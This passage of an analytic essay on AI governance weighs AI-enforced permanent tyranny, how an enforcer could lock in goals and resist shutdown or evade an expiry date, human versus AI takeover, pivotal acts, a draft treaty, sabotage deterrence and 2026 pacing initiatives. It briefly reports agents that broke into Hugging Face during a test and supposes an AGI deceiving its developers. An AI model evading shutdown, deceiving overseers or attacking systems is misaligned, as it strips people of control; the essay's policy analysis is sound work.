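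Caplan thought that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, since a new leader might have different views. But Finnveden and colleagues also mention a then-unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which indicated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways, and one who never aged would still face rivals, rebels and foreign armies.

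If a tyranny has the same chance of ending every year, that chance compounds just as the risks of many independent developers do. A 2 per cent yearly chance gives a 64 per cent chance of ending within fifty years and 98 per cent within two hundred. A 0.1 per cent yearly chance gives only 5 per cent within fifty years, but 63 per cent within a thousand. An estimate of r therefore has to state a period. A tyranny with a constant yearly chance of ending, however small, will almost certainly end eventually, so a regime that is to last forever has to keep lowering that chance towards zero.

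Making a regime permanent is hard because any one remaining danger can eventually end it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regime has a yearly chance of 0.8 per cent of falling to a split among its supporters, 0.6 per cent of ending with the ruler's death, 0.4 per cent of losing to a foreign power and 0.2 per cent of losing to a revolt, for a total of about 2 per cent. If the ruler removes every danger except the foreign one, the chance that the regime ends within fifty years falls from 64 to 18 per cent, but the chance that it ends within five hundred years is still 87 per cent. An AI enforcer matters so much to r because it might remove all of these dangers at once.

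### How an enforcer could close the exits

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that competently pursue almost any fixed goal for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Such an institution would have to preserve its goal, keep acting on it, and stop anyone from interfering.

Writing preserves goals badly, partly because nobody can ask the people who wrote a text such as the Bible what they think of a new technology. With AGI, a ruler could store an entire mind that understood the goal and could apply it to new cases. Computers can protect stored data by keeping several copies and using the version that most copies agree on. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of error at a given point in the data, and the errors are independent, a majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time and a majority of five about 0.001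 per cent. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the ruler would keep copies all over the world.

Keeping the machine loyal to the goal is less certain, because it has to learn about a changing world and learning might alter its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting an untouched copy of the original mind to judge difficult cases. Several copies could receive the facts in different orders and vote, and copies with little experience could supervise those with more. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) compares this to a Supreme Court that could ask the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution meant. If an argument kept changing the machines' values, the institution could withhold it from them. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technology altogether.

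To prevent interference, an institution that already dominated the world economically and militarily could assign a loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about 10 dollars an hour to rent. Running it all year would cost about 88,000 dollars per person, several times an average person's share of world output. But Finnveden and colleagues note that the price of computation has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. At the fastest of those rates, the annual cost per person would be below 300 dollars after ten years. They also think much less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival of similar strength, or leaving for parts of space it did not control.

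Together, these methods could block all four ways a regime might end. AGI systems do not age, and medicine might let human rulers live indefinitely too. Forethought imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate his personality and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Such a regime would have no generals who might break away from it, and its machines could outnumber any rebels. Foreign powers could not intervene if the enforcer could overrule them all.

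Forethought expects that most of the beings people create after AGI will be AI systems, whose preferences their makers can choose, and that parents or governments may eventually be able to choose the preferences of human children too. A dictator could then design a population that sincerely approved of him, and might not need to frighten anyone. This would remove one way for the regime to end, which every society has had so far because each generation has grown up with somewhat different values from its parents.

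These arguments assume an institution with uncontested dominance, which not every enforcer would have. If an enforcer could shut down data centres but states kept their armies, anyone who captured it would still have to fear those armies. The arguments also assume that engineers can align AI. Lock-in needs only a fairly easy kind of alignment, because the AIs need not be smarter than people and the institution can ban any less obedient system that would outcompete them. If even this proves impossible, the danger is the enforcer itself taking over, not a tyrant using it for a million years. Progress in alignment could therefore lower both m and r, making a misaligned enforcer less likely and a captured one harder to remove.

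Lock-in has long been a weak point in arguments about the far future. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), called his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but Finnveden and colleagues mostly argue that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out every way values might drift. They are most confident about lock-in for a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years and accepts stagnation, and less confident for one that lasts trillions of years, partly because it might meet aliens. They also consider that careful moral reflection might lead nearly everyone to the same conclusions, in which case only regimes that refused to reflect could stay fixed on something terrible.

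An outcome could become permanent even though nothing about human society has stayed fixed for long. Forethought compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. Societies have changed because people die, inventions upset the existing order and rivals compete, and all three could stop. This is a good reason not to assume that past turbulence will continue, but it doesn't show how soon society might settle.

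A regime would not need all of these methods from the start. Forethought describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which rulers who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty. If the yearly chance that a tyranny ends starts at 2 per cent but halves every ten years, the chance that it ever ends is only 33 per cent, and nearly all of that falls within the first fifty years. If the rulers of a new tyranny are strengthening their hold on power this quickly, opponents who wait will probably never have a better chance to remove them.

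### Exits written in advance

The designers of an enforcer could try to keep r high by including a way to shut it down in its rules. But the people with the strongest motive to shut it down are the ones it restrains, such as a government that wants to build a forbidden AGI, so the enforcer has to be able to resist them. A worldwide enforcer restrains everybody, so there is no neutral party to control the shutdown. For this reason, the night-watchman proposal allows only procedures fixed in advance to shut the enforcer down. Anyone who captured the enforcer would first try to take control of those procedures.

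The technology that could lock in a tyrant's wishes for a million years could also protect a way out, such as an expiry date. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to have institutions that could be changed only through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This works only if the way out is part of the AI's goal. If its makers give it the goal of preventing dangerous AI and add the end date as a separate instruction, evading the date would serve that goal, because dangerous AI would become possible again the next day.

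Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people reauthorise them. The period could also be measured in computation, since AI might bring about a great deal of change in a few years. Thomas Jefferson wrote to Madison that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. More recently, Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

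Intelsat is an encouraging diplomatic example, but it had no weapons to resist being replaced. If an enforcer had an expiry date, states would also know when the restraint on AGI would end. They could stockpile chips and prepare to start racing that day, and the fear of such a race would be a strong argument for renewing the enforcer each time it was due to expire.

An expiry date still has an important advantage over *amendment by consensus*, the night watchman's procedure for changing or retiring it, because the enforcer ends if the powers fail to agree. Suppose there are five major powers, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing to any given proposal. The enforcer has a 33 per cent chance of ending if all five must agree to end it, and a 67 per cent chance if all five must agree to renew it.

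People would most need to retire the enforcer if one power had captured it, but a consensus rule would also let that power veto the retirement. Letting four out of five powers decide would remove that veto, but it would make it easier for states that wanted to build AGI to vote to retire the enforcer. A captor with enough force could intimidate the other voters under either rule.

The remaining proposal is for the enforcer to hand power to a successor, as Goertzel's Nanny would eventually hand over to a more intelligent AI. This replaces one ruler with another, which could also be misaligned or captured. If each handover has a 5 per cent chance of producing such a successor, ten handovers have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one. The old enforcer could supervise the new one for a while, but it would be a safeguard only while it could take power back, and until it lost that ability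 the handover would not be complete.

The night watchman might instead hand its role over to people. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests that countries might form a world government, much as the American states formed a union, and that the watchman would allow this as long as nobody used coercion. But governments would still have to be capable of taking over, and after a century or two in which a machine made every important decision about AI, few officials might know how to make such decisions.

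A physical exit, such as the power to cut off the enforcer's supplies, might be more dependable than a written one. But if people could use it against a tyrannical enforcer, a country that wanted to build a forbidden AGI could use it too, so raising r this way usually raises l, the chance that the enforcer fails at its job.

### What life under a permanent tyranny would be worth

Many people would say a tyranny with survivors is better than extinction. People living under terrible governments have fallen in love, raised children and found things to laugh about, and most of them wanted to go on living. On this view, v is greater than 0, though perhaps not by much.

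Abundance could raise it considerably. Forethought thinks that an AI-driven boom could create enough wealth to give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy, and a ruler would need little generosity to share some of it. If the world economy were a thousand times its present size, a ruler who gave away one-thousandth of it would distribute as much as the whole world produces now. He also wouldn't need to exploit his subjects if machines did the work.

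But that ruler would also have no practical need to keep anyone else alive, and could take back whatever he had given. People who think a good life includes a say in one's own government would put v fairly low even if everyone were rich. A population designed by its ruler to adore him would be content, so v could be close to 1 if only happiness matters. But that world could be worth little more than an empty one if it matters that people form their own opinions and can act on them.

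Others believe that a permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction. Forethought argues that the people most likely to become global dictators are also more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and might torture their enemies for entertainment. Death ended the suffering of victims under past tyrannies, but a ruler with advanced medicine or digital minds could prolong it. The scale has no lower limit, so v could be −1, −10 or worse.

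The scale so far uses u for both AI takeover and extinction, so it treats takeover as no better than extinction. Tom Davidson (2025) questions this in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He argues that evolution and ordinary life have often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers deliberately reward AI systems for being honest and kind and can monitor them much more closely than a society can monitor its members. He therefore expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average human does.

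Even if AIs are better than humans on average, the ones that take over could be worse than human usurpers. Davidson compares only AIs and humans that seize power, and an AI that did so would be one whose training had failed in some important way. People also know much less about what an AI might value than about what humans value, so the worst AIs might be much worse than the worst people.

He replies first that an AI takeover would mainly show that training had failed to make the AI accept human control, and that the same training might still have given it fairly decent goals. Second, human rulers could also be strongly selected for bad character, since those who seize the world are likely to be self-obsessed, and people do terrible things out of sadism or revenge, motives he considers much less likely in an AI. He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human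 one, but he presents the argument as a rough note for discussion.

This argument is weakest where it relies on the pleasant manner of early 2025 chatbots. Davidson warns that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward them for getting results, and that an AI with such drives might fill the future with something worthless to humans. The incidents of 2026 look more like this pessimistic case. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed no sign of cruelty, but they attacked a company for the sake of a test, which does not suggest that they would have used greater power kindly.

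Seth Herd is more optimistic about human rulers. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), he argues that power corrupts people only when it is insecure. Every ruler in history has had to fear rivals, and many risked death or torture if they fell. Someone with sole control of an obedient superintelligence would be completely safe and could have anything they wanted. Herd believes that most people have more empathy than sadism, and that people with secure and happy lives tend to become kinder over time.

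Herd attributes much of the suffering under past tyrannies to greed and ignorance. King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the people of the Congo for rubber, which a ruler with a superintelligence could manufacture. A regional party chief promised the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. An honest AI adviser would have exposed the flaw in the plan. Herd gives a single ruler a 90 to 99 per cent chance of producing good or very good results, possibly after a rough period, and a 1 to 10 per cent chance of producing very bad ones. He also says that if misalignment were not a concern, he would be undecided between concentrating AI and letting it spread.

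One reader summed up the argument as "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The reader objected that decent people don't hurt others even when they could profit from it, so rulers who committed atrocities for money had already shown their character. Herd replied that profit would no longer be a motive, and that a ruler need only have somewhat more empathy than sadism for the future to be good on average. This is plausible for rulers who did harm reluctantly. It is less reassuring about those who did not care about other people, because such a ruler could ruin lives for a trivial amusement.

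The optimistic view also depends on the ruler's willingness to listen. Herd thinks a ruler would be unlikely to ask his AI for flattery, because he would remember asking for it. Forethought disagrees, arguing that a dictator never has to justify himself or hear an argument he dislikes, so he is less likely than other people to make moral progress. A contribution to *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* objects that Herd seems to assume the same small chance every day that the ruler asks the AI to help him become a better person, when most people would never think of asking. If the chance also shrinks as the ruler gets used to power, even an endless reign might not bring reform, just as the tyranny whose yearly chance of ending keeps halving might never end.

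Davidson partly agrees with Herd. He also notes that people are often cruel for practical reasons, and that a ruler who had cemented his power would have fewer such reasons. Neither can point to a precedent, because no ruler has ever been completely secure. There is some evidence about how cruel people become under threat, but very little about how they would behave after three centuries without one.

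A small chance of an atrocious ruler can outweigh a large chance of a decent one. Suppose a permanent ruler has a 90 per cent chance of producing a future worth 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance of producing a terrible one. If the terrible future is worth −1, the average is 0.71. If it is worth −10, the average is −0.19, which is worse than extinction. With Herd's more optimistic figure of a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the average is 0.79 even if the disaster is worth −10. Two people who agree about what most rulers would do can therefore disagree about whether v is positive.

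### Whose future counts

The choice of v also depends on whose lives a person cares about. If the people alive today matter most, extinction is the worst of the ordinary outcomes because it kills all of them, whereas many could live tolerably under a tyranny. That makes v fairly high unless the regime is very cruel. But a tyranny that falls after two hundred years would end too late for anyone alive today, unless medicine greatly extends their lives, so what matters to them is the chance that it ends within about fifty years.

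People who care most about the long-run future usually reach a lower v, because a permanent tyranny may allow very little of what humanity could otherwise achieve, even if its subjects are comfortable. They often treat extinction as uniquely important because its effects last forever. Forethought disputes this because a tyranny's effects might last just as long. For people focused on the long run, r matters a great deal, since a tyranny that ended after a thousand years would leave almost the whole future intact.

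If humans went extinct, another civilisation might eventually take their place. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. It also puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the universe at around 50 per cent. Saving humanity might therefore be worth, for example, 75 per cent less to the long-run future than it first appears.

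The chance that another civilisation would replace humanity could change the ranking. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that a civilisation as good as a free human one would do so after extinction, but that a permanent human tyranny would prevent any such replacement. If an empty universe is worth 0 and a free civilisation 1, extinction is worth 0.75, so a tyranny worth 0.5 would be worse than extinction. On the scale where extinction is 0, the tyranny is worth (0.5 − 0.75) ÷ (1 − 0.75), or −1. The result depends on very speculative estimates, and it is irrelevant to somebody who cares only about people alive today.

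People who give extra weight to preventing suffering would set v lower still. Extinction ends human suffering, while a cruel regime with advanced technology could inflict it on billions of minds. Even a small chance of such a regime may reasonably lead them to give v a large negative value. People who think *only* suffering matters cannot use the scale at all, because it assumes that a good future is better than extinction, and even a good future would contain some suffering.

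### Combining the two numbers

If people eventually end a tyranny, which has probability r, assume that a good future worth 1 follows. If they never do, which has probability 1 − r, the outcome is worth v. Multiplying each value by its probability and adding the results gives *w*, the expected value of a tyranny whose duration is still unknown:

w = r × 1 + (1 − r) × v = r + (1 − r)v

The table uses chances of escape within fifty years, calculated from yearly chances of 0.1 and 2 per cent. It treats a tyranny that lasts the full fifty years as permanent.

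| Value of a permanent tyranny (v) | w if r is 5% | w if r is 64% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| −1 | −0.90 | 0.28 |
| −10 | −9.45 | −2.96 |

Even if a permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction, a tyranny can be better than extinction if people have a high enough chance (r) of escaping it. That chance must be above 50 per cent if v is −1, and above about 91 per cent if v is −10. Each extra percentage point of r is worth more when the tyranny would be worse.

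The formula assigns the same value to a tyranny that ends as to one that never happened. That may be close enough for the long-run future, since fifty years are a tiny part of a million, but it is badly wrong for the people who live through those years. Suppose somebody cares about the next eighty years, and conditions are worth −1 during forty years of tyranny and 1 during the forty good years that follow. The average is 0, but the formula would count it as 1.

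It also assumes that whatever follows the tyranny is good. Overthrowing a captured enforcer might mean destroying it, which would bring back the unchecked world it was built to prevent. If that world has a 30 per cent chance of ending in extinction and is otherwise good, an escape is worth 0.7 instead of 1. With v at 0 and r at 64 per cent, w then falls from 0.64 to 0.45. A civil war or a second tyranny would lower it further.

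Using averages for v and r in the formula can give the wrong answer if cruelty affects how long a regime lasts. Suppose half of all possible tyrannies are mild, with a v of 0.8, and half are cruel, with a v of −2. If cruelty provokes resistance, so that people have a 60 per cent chance of ending a cruel regime and a 10 per cent chance of ending a mild one, w is 0.31. If cruel regimes last longer instead, and the two chances are swapped, w is −0.39. The formula gives −0.04 in both cases, because the average v is −0.6 and the average r is 35 per cent in each.

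## Adding treaties, deterrence and other less coercive routes

An enforcer could be safer than an unchecked world and still be a bad choice, because something else might be safer than both. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of disaster is 40 per cent in an unchecked world, 30 per cent if the world builds an enforcer, and 20 per cent if it attempts a treaty. Anyone who can have the treaty should then prefer it to the enforcer. Goertzel accepted this standard when he asked his critics for a realistic alternative less odious than his Nanny. In 2011 he could dismiss the options he knew of fairly quickly, but people have since worked out several others in much more detail.

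The figure for any alternative has to account for the chance that it fails. The 20 per cent for the treaty, for example, has to include futures in which governments never sign it, or sign it and cheat, so that AGI spreads unchecked.

### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticised the idea that an AI company should plan a pivotal act. He recommended a *pivotal process* instead, in which many people and institutions reach the same end through legitimate steps. For example, a company might show officials what its systems can do, legislators might then restrict such systems, and governments might later agree on common limits.

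Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought that the first laboratory with a safe AGI should use it to shut down all the others by force. It might hack into their computers and destroy their data, send tiny robots to wreck their hardware, flood the media with campaigns against them, or threaten to do these things unless they stopped. The people Critch met reasoned, much as Yudkowsky does, that if the first laboratory allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an AGI that kills everyone. Critch accepted this premise, except that he would have written "the world" instead of "the first laboratory".

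This small change matters because outsiders could also stop the other laboratories, whereas the case for a pivotal act depends on the assumption that the engineers must do everything themselves at the last minute. Before the laboratory has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

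Critch also thought that planning a pivotal act would do harm even if nobody carried it out. The laboratory would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. These employees would find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which would become less willing to help them. As the team grew, its members would start suspecting newcomers of disloyalty to the plan. If they had a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them. Departing employees would tell other companies about the plan, which would make those companies fear for their property and even their physical safety, race harder and take more risks.

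If Critch is right, an enforcer project increases the danger from the day it begins, because it makes every other developer more reckless. A comparison that includes only the risks after launch would miss this increase.

Critch agreed that humanity should have ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse devices, in case an AI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country built AGI unsafely. He objected to AGI developers planning this and to an AGI carrying it out, since the AGI might be deceiving them. This argument is strong against an enforcer that belongs to a company, but much weaker against one that many governments build openly and control together.

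One reply is that a process would be too slow. If Yudkowsky is right that five other developers could gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the first developer gaining it, there may be no time for ordinary diplomacy. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. Critch would answer that the process should begin well before anyone has AGI, but that helps only if officials find the early demonstrations convincing.

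Another reply is that a process would be too weak. It has to restrain the most reckless developer in the least cooperative country, so persuading most people is not enough. A demonstration might also backfire, since a general who sees an impressive new capability may want it for himself. One of Critch's readers was more hopeful about shocks. The reader argued that a shock like the Covid pandemic can change politicians' priorities without making them wiser, and that people who have already met the officials and prepared a plan can then achieve a great deal.

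The same reader suggested that every plan trades technical ability against political ability. Somebody with an unlimited and perfectly aligned AI could act without anyone's permission, while a plan that the whole world supported would need very little technology. Any realistic plan needs some of both. Critch welcomed this framing, which puts the enforcer at one end of a range of options.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

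*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty that could form part of such a process. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Barnett and Scher, published it in November 2025. The treaty would stop the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely, which the researchers think could take decades.

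The draft treaty limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that computers perform. Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must submit its code and data for review, use only approved methods, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Above 10^24, training is illegal, although the treaty's technical body may make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. These limits are strict enough that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, exceeded the upper one, with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 FLOP.

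The initial enforcers are the United States and China, the only founding members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Each also has a veto over the technical body and runs its own intelligence operation to check on the other. Every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be in a declared facility open to inspection, and governments have 120 days to find them all. Inspectors interview researchers and keep track of where they work, and whistleblowers receive asylum.

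If a country cheats or refuses to join, the members start with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence may sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. It must keep the attack proportionate and stop once the threat has gone, and it may not use the attack to annex territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews each attack afterwards. A target outside the treaty has made no such promise, so the treaty also carries the risk of war that Turchin and colleagues saw in a proactive AI.

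The treaty's great advantage over an enforcer is that nobody has to build a powerful AI to carry it out, so m, the risk that the enforcer is misaligned, almost disappears. The main danger is that the treaty fails to stop somebody, which could happen in several ways.

One procedural weakness is that inspecting a suspected secret site requires a consensus of the Council. Either founding power could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, leaving the other to rely on its spies.

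Small clusters are another problem for the treaty. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, so they would need nearly two years to reach the forbidden 10^24. But if training methods keep improving threefold each year, as they have in the past, then two years from now the same chips could match the results of today's 10^24 FLOP run in about 11 weeks. Progress can also come suddenly, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation by a factor of about seven on its own. This is why the treaty also bans research into more efficient methods, but that ban may be the hardest part to enforce. According to the draft itself, a few researchers with ordinary computers might be enough to pursue an entirely different approach to AI.

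Countries could also leave or stay out. A member that withdraws must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it can still be attacked if it then works on superintelligence. Much of the treaty is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear powers low. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea acquired them after withdrawing. A superintelligence treaty that worked equally well would fail if a single unsafe system is enough to kill everybody.

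The last problem is getting anyone to sign. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that the political will does not exist. It estimates that a halt by the United States alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that one by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years.

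### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States could also restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. If one state seems about to build a superintelligence, its rivals expect it either to dominate them or to lose control of the system. Both outcomes threaten their survival, so they have reason to sabotage the project, and a government that knows this will not attempt it.

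The enforcers are rival states, which use espionage to monitor large AI projects and escalate their responses in steps. A state might first secretly interfere with a training run, then openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. To make the arrangement more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make these steps clear in advance and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They pair deterrence with controls on chips and model weights, because terrorists with a stolen model would have no data centre for states to threaten.

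Nuclear deterrence works partly because states can detect a missile launch, but AI progress has no such obvious moment. A state may act too late if it waits for proof, or start a war over an ordinary commercial model if it acts on suspicion. Deterring AI development also depends on data centres staying vulnerable to attack. A government that buried them underground or spread the work over many small sites might feel safe enough to go ahead.

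Even successful sabotage may only cause a delay. In 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed many of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium, but in June 2025 both countries bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. MIRI's draft is meant to address some of these faults by combining the threat of force with a fixed limit, shared information and a review of each attack.

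In a multi-sovereign variant, several states hold the threat, each with its own intelligence service and perhaps its own advanced AI. Suppose each has a 40 per cent chance of detecting and stopping a given dangerous project, and a 2 per cent chance each year of attacking a harmless one by mistake. If they act independently, two states would stop the dangerous project 64 per cent of the time, and five would do so 92 per cent of the time. But the chance of at least one mistaken attack within ten years would rise from 33 per cent with two states to 64 per cent with five. Adding states would make it harder for any one of them to dominate, but it would also create more occasions for war.

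### Spreading defensive technology first

Defensive acceleration is the least coercive of these routes. Governments and companies would pay for defences and look directly for threats, such as a new pathogen in waste water or an intruder in a computer network. They could leave most AI laboratories alone. Ordinary regulators would enforce the few compulsory parts, such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

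Relying on defences fails if some weapon has no affordable defence. Whether such a weapon exists is disputed, and estimates of misuse largely depend on the answer. The approach can also fail if defences arrive too late. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives the example of software. Engineers may eventually be able to secure every critical computer system, but AI systems that can attack those computers may exist before other AI systems have finished repairing them.

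A misaligned superintelligence is harder to defend against, because it could invent new weapons and might be running some of the defences itself. A defence-first strategy therefore appeals most to people who worry mainly about human misuse. It is also compatible with every other option, because better defences would give a treaty or a deterrent more time to work.

### When restraint is in a state's own interest

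Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that only certain conditions make racing each state's best choice whatever the other does. Critics of a treaty often say that states are in this position, so no agreement could last.

In the model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that its superintelligence causes a catastrophe for both. If the winner has paused, there is no such risk. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1, at which point the winner takes everything. A catastrophe is worth −C, and C has no upper limit because extinction could be much worse than defeat.

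Let L be a state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice. Let σ be the uncertainty about how much capability a superintelligence requires, and let B = 0.15 ÷ σ, which measures how much racing helps. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when:

C ≥ (W × L ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) − 1

Here e is the mathematical constant of about 2.72. If its rival races, the state should still pause when:

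C ≥ (0.85 × W × L ÷ 0.15) × (e^B − 1) − 1

Each state has both thresholds. Both rise with L, so a state that is behind has to fear catastrophe more before it will pause. Depending on where C lies, the states are in one of four "worlds". In Preemption, both race. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise races. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses but the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. The table applies the formulas to a winner-take-all contest with σ = 0.1.

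| World | Evenly matched states | Frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | C below 1.6 | C below 1.0 |
| Trust | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Does not occur | C from 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Safe Harmony | C above 8.9 | C above 3.7 |

A C of 1.6 means that the gap in value between defeat and catastrophe is 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. Two evenly matched governments that really believed superintelligence might kill everyone would probably put C above this threshold, and would then prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. They could still race because neither trusted the other. The threshold drops to about 0.8 if W falls to 0.7 or σ rises to 0.2. States are therefore more willing to pause when the loser would share in the benefits, or when nobody is sure how to build a superintelligence.

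The four worlds call for different remedies. In Trust, inspections may be enough, because neither state wants to cheat if it is sure the other is not cheating. Wagman (2026) similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes would not require the two countries to trust each other. In Preemption, inspections would only confirm that the rival is racing, so an agreement would also need penalties that make racing less attractive. In Subversion, only the laggard has to change its mind. The frontrunner could threaten it or offer it something, such as the access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses that MIRI's draft would give to members.

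A serious limitation of the model is that even if both states pause, one of them still wins the race and its superintelligence is perfectly safe. The "moratorium" is closer to careful development than to the long halt in MIRI's draft, and the model assumes that care is enough to solve alignment. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that they leave out later moves, additional states, domestic politics and the possibility that the loser builds a superintelligence afterwards. They expect that more states would make a pause harder to sustain. The 15 per cent figure comes from their reading of expert surveys, whose results vary widely. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence.

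They also suggest that governments are coming to see losing control of AI as more damaging, and that a pause may therefore be closer than people assume. Their evidence includes the declaration 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, the creation of several national AI safety institutes, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so official concern has not risen steadily.

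### What the initiatives of 2026 bind anyone to do

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It argues that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. The statement contains no commitments, not even to stop work if the government refuses. It resembles what Critch recommended in that people inside the companies are asking outsiders for help instead of planning to disable their competitors.

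Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, followed in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, and it could withdraw that commitment.

Later that month, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", his administration's preferred term for AI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

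On 30 November, Amodei published a second part of his essay and announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he did not attribute the delay to any safety incident and that smaller research projects are continuing. Anthropic is giving up time, but the delay does not bind other developers, and Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses.

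Amodei's proposals for a federal law would go much further. The Chinese edition of the article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, sets out five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed auditors test the models, and a regulator can ban the release of a dangerous one.
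3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies.
4. The law limits how far AI may improve itself without people.
5. The law deliberately restrains the most capable models, preferably by forbidding developers to train or deploy a model above a certain level of capability without matching safeguards.

He also suggested an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a much stronger new model could not be used to help improve its successors. This is only a proposal so far, but companies in the United States would have to comply if Congress made it law.

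Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to show that it had reliable safeguards for each level before moving up to the next. UA.News notes that they did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It also says that companies may be unable to do this by themselves, because competitors who agree to slow down together could be breaking the law against cartels.

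A national law that slowed American AI development would also slow Chinese developers, because they learn from American models and methods. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not do so. A slowdown would therefore shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If American companies merely held back finished models for longer, the gap might not shrink at all.

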